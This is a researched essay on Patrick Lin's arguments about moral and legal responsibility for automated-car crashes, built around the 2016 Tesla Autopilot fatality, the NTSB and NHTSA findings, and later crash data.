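# Patrick Lin on responsibility and liability for automated driving crashes

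## Lin's writings and the 2016 Tesla crash

Patrick Lin is a professor of philosophy at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo. Since 2013 he has written about who is responsible when an automated car crashes. According to Cal Poly's *Patrick Lin* page, he directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which the university set up in 2007 to study the risks and social effects of new technologies. Much of his writing on crashes is for general readers. In 2013 The Atlantic published *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, and in July of that year Wired published *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think*. That magazine also published his piece on cars with adjustable ethics settings in August 2014. The fullest of these texts is a 2015 book chapter, *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, which also appeared in an English edition of the volume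 dated 2016. He has also written for Forbes and, in 2016 and 2018, for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. This report does not use his Forbes article of 1 July 2016, "Is Tesla Responsible for the Deadly Crash On Auto-Pilot? Maybe."

In the chapter, Lin uses "autonomous", "self-driving", "driverless" and "robot" interchangeably, mainly for future vehicles that may run for long periods without human help. The Tesla that crashed in Florida in May 2016 could not do that, and much of the argument over who was responsible depends on that difference.

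### Levels of automation and kinds of responsibility

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Three of them matter here.

- **Level 2:** the software steers and controls speed, while the human watches the road throughout and steps in unprompted when something goes wrong.
- **Level 3:** the software does all the driving under stated conditions and watches the road itself, but the human must take over when it asks.
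- **Level 4:** within its stated conditions the software also copes with its own failures, for instance by pulling over, so nobody has to stand ready.

In 2016, Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system, which assists a human driver. Yet *Tesla Autopilot Crash*, Lin's 2016 article for IEEE Spectrum, introduces the Tesla as one of the company's "self-driving cars". The term was common at the time, but it is misleading because it directs attention to whether the car drove well, when with a Level 2 car we also have to ask whether the maker did enough to keep the human driving.

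"Responsible" also has several meanings. Someone causes a crash if it would not have happened without their act or failure to act. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure at the wheel can cause a pile-up without being to blame for it. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if they can rightly be blamed or praised for it, whatever the law says. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy, such as an employer who has to pay for a delivery driver's carelessness.

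Crash cases often involve negligence or product liability. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. A driver who reads a text message and runs into a stopped car is negligent. Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm from a defect in design, manufacture or warnings. If a brake hose leaves the factory with a crack and later bursts, the injured person can recover from the maker in most American states without showing that anyone at the factory was careless. A warning does not excuse every danger. A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2018) illustrates this with an imaginary automaker that sells an outrageously dangerous car with a notice admitting the danger.

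### The crash near Williston

Joshua Brown was 40, owned a technology company in Ohio, and had bought his Tesla Model S new in 2015. On Saturday 7 May 2016 he finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, and set off for the next one in North Carolina. The most detailed account of the drive is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The report's timings come from the car's log, which investigators had to rely on Tesla to extract and interpret because only the company had the software to read it.

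The trip lasted 41 minutes, with Autopilot on for 37 of them. Autopilot combined a cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows behind slower traffic, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The last stretch ran along US Highway 27A, which has two lanes each way and a wide median. It is not a motorway, because side roads and driveways open directly onto it. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but the software did not enforce this. It classed US-27A as a "preferred" road and would have let the car go 90 mph there. Brown raised the cruise speed to 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone, a minute and 51 seconds before the crash, and the log records no action by him after that.

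Frank Baressi was driving a truck with a refrigerated trailer in the opposite direction. He turned left across Brown's side of the highway, toward a local road, although Brown had the right of way. The afternoon was clear and dry, and the sun was high and behind the Tesla. The road crests 1,132 feet before the junction, which at 74 mph gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, made its own reconstruction. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of its defect investigation, estimates that Brown should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds.

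Autopilot did not slow the car. The collision warning did not sound, the automatic emergency brake did not engage, and Brown neither braked nor steered. At 4:36 p.m. the Tesla struck the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, losing its roof. It continued for about 910 feet, through a drainage culvert and two wire fences and into a utility pole. Brown died of head injuries, and Baressi was unhurt.

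NHTSA explains why the software did nothing. The emergency brake needed the camera and the radar to detect the same threat. The camera system identified vehicles partly from a large set of images of their rear ends, and it would not classify the side of a trailer as a true target. The radar targeted vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. On a test track after the crash, neither a Model S nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA also asked a dozen carmakers about their systems, and none said it had designed its emergency brake for crossing traffic.

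Tesla's public statement, "A Tragic Loss", as reprinted in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016), said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. This suggests that the lighting caused both to miss it. The NTSB found instead that the system "was not designed to" identify a truck crossing the car's path, and a witness who had been driving behind Baressi told its investigators that glare was not a problem. The log records that Brown did not react, but not what he noticed.

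Tesla added in the statement that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with one per 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States. One death is far too few to establish a rate, and the comparison is between miles on roads where drivers chose to use Autopilot and miles on every kind of road in every kind of vehicle. Tesla also reminded drivers, in a passage quoted by WRAL TechWire, that Autopilot "is not perfect and still requires the driver to remain alert".

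The car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes he used Autopilot, according to the NTSB. It displayed seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime. News reports emphasized these ignored warnings; Fortune's *Tesla Driver in Fatal 'Autopilot' Crash Got Numerous Warnings, Officials Say* (2017) is typical. But touching the wheel was the car's only test of whether he was alert, and each time he did so soon enough to reset the sequence before a second, louder chime sounded. Above 45 mph, the first warning took between one and five minutes to appear, and at one point he went nearly six minutes between alerts without his hands on the wheel.

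### Was Brown watching a film?

Soon after the news broke, Lin wrote an article mainly about whether the lives that automation might save should outweigh one death. In it, he says that a human in an ordinary car would have seen the truck, "instead of watching a Harry Potter movie, as reports suggest". Those reports came largely from Baressi, who told the Associated Press that the film was still playing when Brown died, though CBS News noted that he admitted he had only heard it. Baressi's lawyer told Fortune (2016) that another witness had supposedly seen the film on a screen, but said he could not verify this.

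The physical evidence that Brown was watching a video is thin. The Florida Highway Patrol found a portable DVD player and a laptop in the wreck. Neither was running after the crash, according to a news item in the AI Incident Database, and the police could not tell whether Brown had been using either one when he hit the truck. Terrence Mulligan, one of the first people to reach the car, went up to it twice and neither saw nor heard a video. He also never saw Baressi at the scene, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of *Tesla driver in fatal crash wasn't watching video, witness tells investigators* (2017). An NTSB investigator found no Harry Potter file on one of Brown's laptops. The second laptop was too damaged for normal data recovery, according to another report in the database.

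The Brown family's lawyer called the story that Brown was watching a film "unequivocally false", but the evidence neither supports nor disproves it. The NTSB found no sign that any device was in use, got inconclusive results from the phone and one laptop, and said that it could not determine why Brown was inattentive. Lin's point about the truck doesn't depend on the story, since it requires only that a driver failed to react to something in plain view for several seconds. But the story does affect how much we blame Brown, because putting on a film at 74 mph is reckless in a way that most drivers would say they are not, whereas without the film we know only that he stopped paying attention, for unknown reasons, in a car that allowed it.

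### What the two agencies concluded

NHTSA, which can pursue recalls, closed its investigation in January 2017. It had found no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the emergency brake, and no incident in which they had failed to work as designed. NHTSA noted that a risk arising from misuse can itself count as a safety defect if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable, and it described a distraction of more than seven seconds as uncommon but foreseeable. It therefore ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stop paying attention or fall asleep, and NHTSA judged that the company's safeguards appeared to address the unreasonable part of the risk. Tesla had also updated the system in September 2016 to change the timing of the warnings and lock out drivers who kept ignoring them.

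NHTSA's closing report does not mention fault, and it states that ending the investigation is not a finding that no defect exists. Automotive News, in the article about Mulligan, incorrectly wrote that NHTSA had determined Tesla was "not at fault".

According to the same report, the rate of crashes serious enough to set off an airbag fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. Tesla went on to cite this figure often, but it deserves little weight. The calculation covered every mile the cars drove, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it cannot isolate Autopilot's effect, and a commentary at Robohub pointed out that neither Tesla nor NHTSA had released the underlying data.

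The NTSB reported in September 2017 that the probable cause was Baressi's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It named Autopilot's "operational design" as a contributing factor because the design let Brown disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. The board criticized steering-wheel contact as a measure of attention, because driving is a visual task and a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. It also objected that the software could detect the type of road but left the driver to decide whether Autopilot was suitable for it. The board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways of sensing whether the driver is engaged.

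One board member, Christopher Hart, added a sharper statement, which the chairman joined. Hart called the crash an example of automation introduced "because we can". He said that few owners read the manual, and that even one who did might reasonably take US-27A for a highway. He thought the name "Autopilot" could lead ordinary drivers to believe they don't need to pay attention at all. NHTSA had treated the name as outside the scope of its investigation.

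NHTSA found no defect while the NTSB faulted the design, mostly because the two agencies were answering different questions. NHTSA was looking for a defect that would justify further action against the maker, and it relied heavily on what the systems were meant to do and what rival systems could do. A product can pass that test and still suit its users badly. The NTSB can criticize a design without finding a defect, because it looks for whatever contributed to an accident and could contribute to the next. The two agencies agree completely about the emergency brake.

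NHTSA and the NTSB do disagree about driver monitoring. NHTSA was satisfied with Tesla's safeguards, whereas the NTSB concluded that the steering-wheel check on Brown's car did not effectively keep a driver engaged. The log supports the NTSB's conclusion, because it records only 25 seconds of contact with the wheel in 37 minutes, yet the car's warnings never went past the first chime. NHTSA was partly judging the updated software, but the update let the driver choose where to use Autopilot, and the NTSB observed that Autopilot would still run on any road with adequate lane markings.

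Neither document decides liability. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of evidence in suits for damages. There is no verdict either. Tesla said in *Misfortune* (2016), a blog post of 6 July, that nobody had brought a product liability claim over the crash. The family's lawyer said in June 2017 that the family had taken no legal action, and by that September neither he nor Tesla would tell Fortune (2017) whether they had reached a settlement. The Florida Highway Patrol did cite Baressi for failing to yield, a noncriminal traffic violation.

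## Why programmed decisions put more responsibility on the maker

Lin expects more of carmakers than of drivers mainly because carmakers have time to think. Lin made the argument in The Atlantic in 2013, and much of his later writing on crashes builds on it. In outline:

1. When a driver reacts badly in a sudden emergency, we excuse the driver because there was no time to think.
2. People who have time to think before they decide do not have that excuse.
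3. Programmers and makers decide in advance, with time, how an automated car will respond in an emergency.
4. When the response turns out badly, they therefore answer for more than a driver who did the same thing.

We ordinarily excuse a driver's reflexes in an emergency. If a driver startled by an animal swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family, Lin thinks a prosecution would be unlikely on those facts alone, because the driver acted without forethought, bad intent or negligence. The excuse covers only the reflex, so we would still blame the driver for reading a message when the animal appeared, however fast the emergency unfolded.

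Premeditation by itself shows only that a maker needs a good reason for its design, while a driver might be excused without one. A maker that had plenty of time can't plead haste, but it may have done nothing wrong. A surgeon who plans an operation for a week and still loses the patient is not to blame if the plan was sound. Lin often seems to accept this. He says that a true dilemma has no answer that will satisfy everyone, and that it matters how well a maker can defend the answer it picks. At other times he goes further and compares programmed harm to murder.

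### The intersection case

An automated car has stopped at an intersection to let some children cross. It detects a pickup truck about to hit it from behind. The collision would damage the car and, at worst, might give its occupant whiplash. The maker has programmed the car to avoid rear-end collisions when it can do so safely, so it turns right. The truck continues through the gap, kills two of the children and seriously injures others.

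Lin holds that the car, or the person in it, killed the children by removing what protected them, much as you would kill a man by pulling away his shield during gunfire. He grants that a human driver might have done the same in a panic. But a programmer made that decision a year or more in advance. If she chose this outcome deliberately, Lin says, it could count as "premeditated homicide", and if she was unaware that it could happen, as "gross negligence".

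This leaves out the most likely programmer, who knew that something like this could happen, thought it very rare, and kept the rule because dodging usually prevents injuries. Lin's discussion of the trolley problem, a thought experiment from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, supplies a test of whether she intended the children's deaths. In one version, a bystander can switch a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man in front of it. Lin suggests that pushing the man seems worse because the person who pushes needs him to be hit, whereas the person at the switch foresees a death but hopes the victim will escape. By that test, the programmer does not intend the deaths, because her rule would work just as well if the truck stopped in time.

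Lin has written that premeditation is "the difference between manslaughter and murder" (Stanford CIS, *Should a driverless car kill the kid or the retiree?*). In most American states, however, malice (roughly, an intent to kill or an extreme indifference to life) separates the two, and premeditation usually raises murder to the first degree. Engineers routinely accept a small risk of death for a larger gain in safety. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) mention the glued-in windshield, which makes cars safer overall but might delay a rescue long enough for someone to bleed to death. Nobody thinks the windshield's designers would be guilty of murder if that happened.

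The comparison with murder is closer when the software picks whom to hit. Lin uses "crash-optimization" to mean programming a car to choose the least harmful course in an unavoidable crash. Suppose the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. That rider is more likely to survive, so a rule that minimizes harm steers the car toward the one who took more care. The programmer doesn't need anyone to be hit and would prefer the car to have an empty lane to steer into. But she has chosen in advance which group of people will bear a risk, and she owes them a justification even if she wishes them no harm. Lin compares such rules to targeting, which is fair for the motorcyclists but much less so for the children at the intersection.

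Negligence fits the intersection case better. The car had already detected the children, since it had stopped for them, and the maker could have programmed it to stay stopped while people were crossing in front of it. If competent engineers would have thought of that, leaving it out was careless, and probably a design defect too, whether or not we call it homicide. Lin also doesn't discuss the truck driver's share of the blame for being about to hit a stationary car.

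### When the car takes the wheel

In another of Lin's cases, a human driver is about to run over five pedestrians, on purpose or through inattention. The car's crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves right, the only way it can, killing one pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. Lin retells the case in his 2017 Forbes column, *Here's How Tesla Solves A Self-Driving Crash Dilemma*, and says that either choice is defensible.

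If only the number of deaths matters, the car should swerve. The case for doing nothing depends on the difference between killing, which causes a death that would not have happened otherwise, and letting die, which is failing to stop something already under way. If the system does not intervene, the driver kills five people and the maker has at most failed to save them, but if it swerves, the maker's product kills someone who was in no danger. In the column, Lin says that a maker who leaves the driver in control has "no responsibility for creating an accident", and that many ethicists and lawyers recognize a greater duty not to kill.

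American law makes a similar distinction. A passer-by usually has no legal duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who carelessly injures a stranger may have to pay damages. In Lin's example, the family of the one pedestrian would have an obvious claim to bring against the maker, while the families of the five would first seek compensation from the driver. A company that wanted to avoid lawsuits might therefore prefer a system that never swerves, even if more people died.

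But unlike a passer-by, the maker sold the car, and product liability can cover what a design leaves out. If other companies' cars could swerve safely in such a situation, the families of the five could argue that this one was defective because it couldn't. Comparison with other companies' cars can also help the maker. After the Florida crash, NHTSA found no defect in an emergency brake that didn't respond to crossing trucks, and no other maker it asked had designed one that would.

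Lin's own second premise creates a further difficulty, because a maker who decides that the system will never take the wheel has also decided in advance, with time to consider who may die. If having that time removes the excuse for a bad swerve, it also removes the excuse for wrongly failing to swerve. Killing may still be worse than letting die, but the maker can't claim, as a startled onlooker could, that there was no time to think.

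The distinction also gives the maker much less protection once the software is doing all the driving. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) describes Foot's explanation that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. The driver of a runaway trolley will kill someone on either track, so he has two duties not to harm and may choose the lesser harm. A bystander who diverts the trolley harms one person in order to help five. Thomson at first thought this was permissible, but later abandoned that view. In Lin's case, the software starts as the bystander because a human was driving. In a car that drives itself, the software is the driver, so continuing straight into five people would be killing them.

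### Who brings the risk onto the road?

Lin also suggests that whoever introduces a new risk should bear the most harm when it materializes. In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, he offers this as a possible moral and legal principle that might protect cyclists from the new risk of the "robot car". Elsewhere he applies it to the people in the car, who arguably should accept more of the danger than the pedestrians around them because they chose to take the machine onto a public road.

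This could be very demanding. Lin imagines you in an automated car on a narrow cliff road, where you meet a school bus partly in your lane. The bus holds 28 children and a driver, so 30 people are at risk, including you. If each had a one in three chance of dying, a collision would kill ten on average, whereas driving off the cliff would kill only you. Both the arithmetic and the principle support driving off the cliff. But in Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?*, Lin says he wouldn't want his car to sacrifice him to save one or two others, though he thinks it plainly wrong for a car to put its occupant first no matter how many people would die.

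Either the owner or the maker could be said to introduce the risk, since the owner puts a particular car on a particular road and the maker sells the whole model and decides how it behaves. Only the people in the car can bear the physical danger, but the financial cost can fall on either the owner or the maker. When the software is what makes the risk new, the maker is the better candidate to bear that cost, because the owner can neither inspect the software nor change it. An owner who just travels by car imposes the same risk as any other driver, or a smaller one if the automated car is safer.

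An owner who chooses how the car behaves might take on more responsibility. In *Here’s a terrible idea*, Lin (2014) considers a setting that lets one customer put their own life first and another minimize harm to everyone. He says the maker might then escape blame for the hard choices, and users might become solely responsible. His premises imply this because they attach responsibility to whoever decides in advance. But "solely" seems too strong, because the maker would still decide which settings to offer.

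Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that all users of automated cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on miles driven. They argue that all users take much the same risk of hurting someone, and that the person whose car crashes has merely been unlucky. Makers would remain liable in cases like the Ford Pinto. By Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's account, Ford put the Pinto on sale although it knew of major safety defects and thought them too expensive to fix. They also want makers to keep some liability in other cases, as an incentive to improve, but not so much that it stops them from developing cars that would save lives.

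For a crash that no reasonable design would have prevented, this approach is better than anything Lin offers. The victim gets paid, and nobody has to pretend that the owner or the programmer did something wrong. It helps less in the intersection case, where the complaint is that somebody wrote a bad rule. Lin's programmer did not know of the defect, so the Pinto exception doesn't clearly apply to her, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin leave open how much further a maker's liability should go.

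### Rare dilemmas and ordinary crashes

Lin acknowledges that these cases are contrived, and told an audience that people dislike the trolley problem "because it's so fake" (Fortune, 2016). He defends thought experiments on the grounds that they isolate one variable at a time, as laboratory experiments do. For example, researchers have sent spiders into space to see how they spin webs without gravity, and the experiment is still useful even though spiders don't live there.

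*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reviews several stronger objections to the trolley comparison. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving too fast to avoid a crash is also moving too fast to make a meaningful choice about it. Rebecca Davnall argues that for a car in working order, braking hard is always safer than veering off. An earlier paper by Nyholm and Smids, *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, identified three differences between trolley cases and the programming of real cars, two of which matter most here. In a trolley case we know exactly what each choice will lead to, whereas a carmaker has to work with probabilities. Trolley cases also set aside legal and moral responsibility, which nobody can do after a real crash. Nyholm now thinks the comparison is useful as one method among several.

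The objection about responsibility mostly does not apply to Lin, because he uses the cases to discuss responsibility. The objection about certainty is more serious. His readers know that the truck will kill the children if the car moves, but a real programmer would know only that dodging sometimes endangers other people, and would have to estimate how often. This uncertainty is a reason to judge the rule by how it performs across all the situations it covers.

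Regulators have also limited such choices. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, a car may swerve only if that is at least as safe as braking, causes no collision with anyone in its new path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Swerving into Lin's lone pedestrian would break the second condition. Hölzer, whom Mercedes-Benz employs to work on the ethics of automated driving, concludes that braking should be the default. Lin had already objected that braking can be more dangerous on a wet road or with a tailgater behind. He is right, but a default can have exceptions, and a maker whose cars brake unless there is good evidence for swerving can defend its choice more easily than one whose cars try to choose whom to hit.

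Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, raise a problem for Lin's third premise. Automated cars rely on machine learning, so engineers train the software on many examples instead of writing a rule for each situation. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing over how much of the training data should show unavoidable accidents. More such examples might make the car behave better in those accidents but worse in everyday traffic. A team that wanted to save as many lives as possible might therefore leave unavoidable accidents out of the data. In some rare crash, the resulting car might hit five people when it could have hit one, although nobody had decided that it should.

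When a car's response comes from a learning algorithm, it makes little sense to say that the programmers premeditated a death, though they did decide, with plenty of time, what to train the car on and how to test it. According to Santa Clara University's abstract for a talk by Lin at the Tech Museum of Innovation, decisions from learning algorithms also "seem premeditated in an important sense", and the ethical and legal implications are unclear. It would be more accurate to say that the programmers premeditated the training but not the particular response.

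The argument for holding makers more responsible applies to ordinary crashes, and Lin's best examples are ordinary ones. He says automakers make ethical judgments "all the time" when they decide what a car will detect and how it will react, according to Stanford CIS's *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car*. The Florida Tesla crash involved no choice between victims. The car didn't respond to the truck because its designers had built the system around vehicles traveling in the same direction, although they had time to consider trucks that were not. We don't need the trolley problem to ask whether that limit was reasonable for a system sold in 2015.

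### The argument from lives saved

One death in 130 million miles is too little evidence to show how many lives Autopilot would save, though many people think that worrying about one death misses the point because automated driving will save so many others. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued this way when a reporter asked why he had not considered the Florida crash material enough to disclose. He replied that Autopilot, had it been universally available, would have saved about half a million of the million or more people who die on the world's roads each year, and told the reporter to "do the bloody math". His figure assumes that Autopilot would roughly halve the death rate everywhere, including on roads it was never meant for.

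Lin accepts that numbers matter but replies that different people would die. Suppose human drivers kill ten residents of a town each year, and automated cars reduce the toll to six. If four of those six would have died anyway, the cars have saved six people and killed two who would have lived, for a net gain of four. Lin had given a larger example in Wired in 2013, in which automated cars save 20,000 American lives a year but cause 4,000 new deaths, for a net saving of 16,000. He then asked whether we would accept cars that saved all 32,000 people who then died each year but killed 31,000 others, for a net saving of 1,000. He thought that we would hesitate, and that any fixed ratio of lives saved to lives lost would be arbitrary.

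In the same article, however, he questioned how serious the worry was. If chance decides who dies on the roads now, there is no reason why those people should die rather than others. No one has a right never to be the victim of an accident, so the new victims' rights have not necessarily been violated.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer more fully that we should judge the change by the risks people face beforehand. Someone who takes a plane because it is safer than a boat has chosen well even if the plane crashes. In the town, if the danger is spread evenly, everyone's yearly chance of being killed falls from ten in 10,000 to six in 10,000. The two new victims' risk fell too, so they had as much reason as anyone to welcome the cars.

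Their answer works only if nobody's risk goes up. Suppose that 1,000 of the residents are cyclists, that human drivers killed one of them a year, and that automated cars kill three because they are bad at detecting bicycles. The town's total is still six, but a cyclist's risk has tripled. Hölzer warns of this kind of shift in risk, from people inside cars to more vulnerable people outside them. Lin's reply therefore has little force unless the new victims belong to a group that the technology has made less safe.

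A large and fairly shared benefit would be a reason to allow the cars on the road, but it would not settle who is responsible for a particular crash. A company whose product saves thousands of people can still owe damages to someone injured by a careless part of the design.

Lin treats Brown, the Tesla driver, as one of the new victims. In a car without Autopilot, he writes, Brown would have seen the truck and braked or swerved, and "He wouldn't have died." This is probable, but Lin states it as a certainty. A driver who has to steer can't ignore the road for long, and the NTSB attributed Brown's inattention to overreliance on the automation. But the board could not say why he stopped watching, and people in ordinary cars get distracted too. Lin himself earlier lists distraction among the human failings that cause about 90 percent of crashes.

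## Handing control back to the driver and disclosing the system's limits

Lin argues in his 2015 chapter that carmakers often can't count on handing control back to the driver when the software meets something it can't handle. A driver who has been reading or napping may need up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of what is happening around the car, while a typical crash leaves one or two seconds to react. Lin concludes that the car must be responsible for the decision whenever it is unreasonable to expect a timely handover.

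At 65 mph a car travels about 29 meters a second, so it covers 29 to 58 meters in the one to two seconds Lin allows for a crash, and about 1.2 kilometers in 40 seconds. To give 40 seconds' notice of a stopped truck, the car would have to recognize it from more than a kilometer away. The software can far more easily give notice of something it can predict from a map, such as the end of a motorway, so Lin's argument applies to sudden hazards and not to every handover.

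Lin uses "responsible" here to mean that the car has to make the decision. To decide who is to blame for a bad decision, we also need the premise that people are not to blame for failing to do what they could not have done. Suppose a maker tells drivers they may read, and the car returns control two seconds before impact. The driver did nothing wrong by reading and had no real chance to avoid the crash afterward, so the maker can't defend itself by pointing out that a human was in control at the end. But if the maker told the driver to keep watching, we can blame the driver for looking away, even if it was too late to recover once the truck appeared.

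### Where the 40 seconds come from

Lin cites two works for the figure, one by Noah Goodall and one by Natasha Merat and colleagues, who ran driving simulator experiments. In *Transition to Manual*, a related 2014 article, Merat and colleagues report that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. This measures how smoothly people drive, and a driver whose steering still wanders may already have seen the truck and be able to brake.

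Most later experiments measure how quickly a driver touches the wheel or a pedal after an alert. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of a little under three seconds, with faster reactions in urgent situations. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let drivers take over without urgency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

A driver can take hold of the controls before understanding the traffic around the car. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people short clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct what they had seen. Seven to 12 seconds was enough for people to place the other cars, but they might need 20 or more to judge how fast those cars were moving.

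Forty seconds is therefore close to the worst case, and a maker could shorten the time by not letting drivers nap. But Lin's argument also holds for much shorter times. Three seconds is too long when the crash is two seconds away, and a driver who grabs the wheel sooner may not yet know which way to turn it.

UN Regulation 157 already adopts much of Lin's conclusion for Level 3 cars. After asking the driver to take over, the car must keep driving. If the driver doesn't respond, it must bring itself to a stop, normally waiting at least ten seconds after the request before it begins. It must also handle any collision risk that arises in the meantime.

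### In 2016 supervision failed, not a handover

Autopilot did not prompt Joshua Brown to take over before the Florida crash because it had not identified the truck as a threat. As the driver of a Level 2 car, he was already supposed to be watching the road. The 40-second figure does not explain his death, because it applies to drivers who are allowed to look away until the car prompts them to take over.

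Supervision is in one respect the harder task, because the driver gets no signal when it is time to take over. Antonio Loro, an urban planner, made this point a week after the news broke, in Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot* (2016). He described an early flight-simulator study in which people were better at catching an automation failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People watch a system less closely the longer it works. Brown had posted a video that April in which he credited Autopilot with saving him from a collision with a boom-lift truck and said he "wasn't watching that direction". The video doesn't show what he was doing in May, but a driver has some reason to trust a car more after it has just rescued him.

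There is now much more evidence than one crash. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these frontal crashes the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

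| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds to respond. Yet in 135 incidents where the agency could trace the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, much as Brown's car had done seven years earlier. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid that crash too.

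These figures cover only crashes, so they can't show how often drivers supervise Autopilot well. There is also no reliable crash rate to compare them with, because Tesla receives data mostly from crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag or a similar device. But the figures do show that inattention is a recurring pattern, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to treat each case as one person's lapse.

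Some of the crashes did involve a handover, but the driver seems not to have noticed it. A driver who thinks the car is still steering has not begun to regain situation awareness. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control running. NHTSA found 55 crashes in which drivers had apparently done this by accident, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

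Lin's problem has also recurred with Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires supervision. NHTSA (2026) reviewed crashes in which common road conditions had impaired the cameras and the system warned the driver only immediately before impact, or not at all. In each crash, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The drivers should have been watching, but a warning that comes too late to act on can't count as a safeguard.

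### What makers should tell people

Lin's remedy for much of this is disclosure. He wants manufacturers to set accurate expectations with users and the general public, and to explain in advance any design choice that may decide who lives. His case of the car on the cliff road, which might sacrifice its occupant to spare a school bus, is partly about consent. He calls such a sacrifice perhaps noble if voluntary, "but criminal if not". Drivers may choose to give up their own lives, he says, but it is a different matter for a machine to sacrifice them when they never knew it could.

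Lin also thinks users and the press would be more forgiving if a maker had explained beforehand that self-sacrifice was a deliberate feature. That prediction about public reaction is plausible, but disclosure doesn't make the feature right, since a company could also disclose an indefensible rule. The better reason to disclose is that other people can then examine the maker's reasoning before a fatal crash.

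A buyer who learns that the car may sacrifice its occupant can buy something else, but disclosure doesn't let a pedestrian opt out of encountering the car. Lin wants manufacturers to tell the public that they too could become victims. Publishing the car's rules would at least let people object or press a regulator to change them, though hearing about a risk isn't the same as consenting to it.

Lin's examples mostly concern rare dilemmas, but the limits that matter on an ordinary drive are which objects the car fails to detect and on which roads. Tesla warned drivers about some of these limits. Drivers had to turn Autopilot on and click through several notices, including one quoted by Digital Trends stating that the cruise control "can not detect all objects" and might miss a stationary vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. *Ethical Implications* (2019), which applies a software engineers' code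 of ethics to Autopilot, reports that Tesla's defenders consider such advice adequate and think drivers should be responsible for the system's mistakes.

The defense has some force, because an owner who accepts those terms and then ignores the road has broken a clear promise and can't claim there was no warning. But the quoted warning doesn't specifically mention trucks crossing the car's path, the limit that mattered to Brown. It is also so broad that a driver whose car brakes correctly every day will soon take it less seriously.

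Warnings work best when people can act on them, as with an instruction not to use Autosteer on roads with side turnings. But even a more specific warning can't enable anyone to watch a competent machine for 40 minutes without their attention drifting. Loro concluded that the technology must be "easy to use well, and hard to use poorly", and suggested more frequent alerts or cameras that track the driver's eyes. He accepted that frequent alerts make a car less attractive to buyers. Stanford CIS made the related legal point in 2018 that driver inattention is both foreseeable and foreseen. If a maker knows that many people will not follow an instruction, it has to design for them too.

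### Testing on people who never agreed

Lin worries most about consent when a company is still developing the product. In Stanford CIS's *Future Safety of Autonomous Vehicles Highlighted at Conference*, he compares early rollout to rushing a drug to market before anyone fully knows its dangers, and speaks of "Human Guinea pigs". According to an article on MacSurfer, he thinks road testing is a kind of "human-subject research" that should perhaps need approval from an ethics board, as medical trials do, because a car in public affects everyone near it, while most gadgets affect mainly their users. A milder example he gives is the navigation app Waze, which can send heavy traffic down quiet streets where children play.

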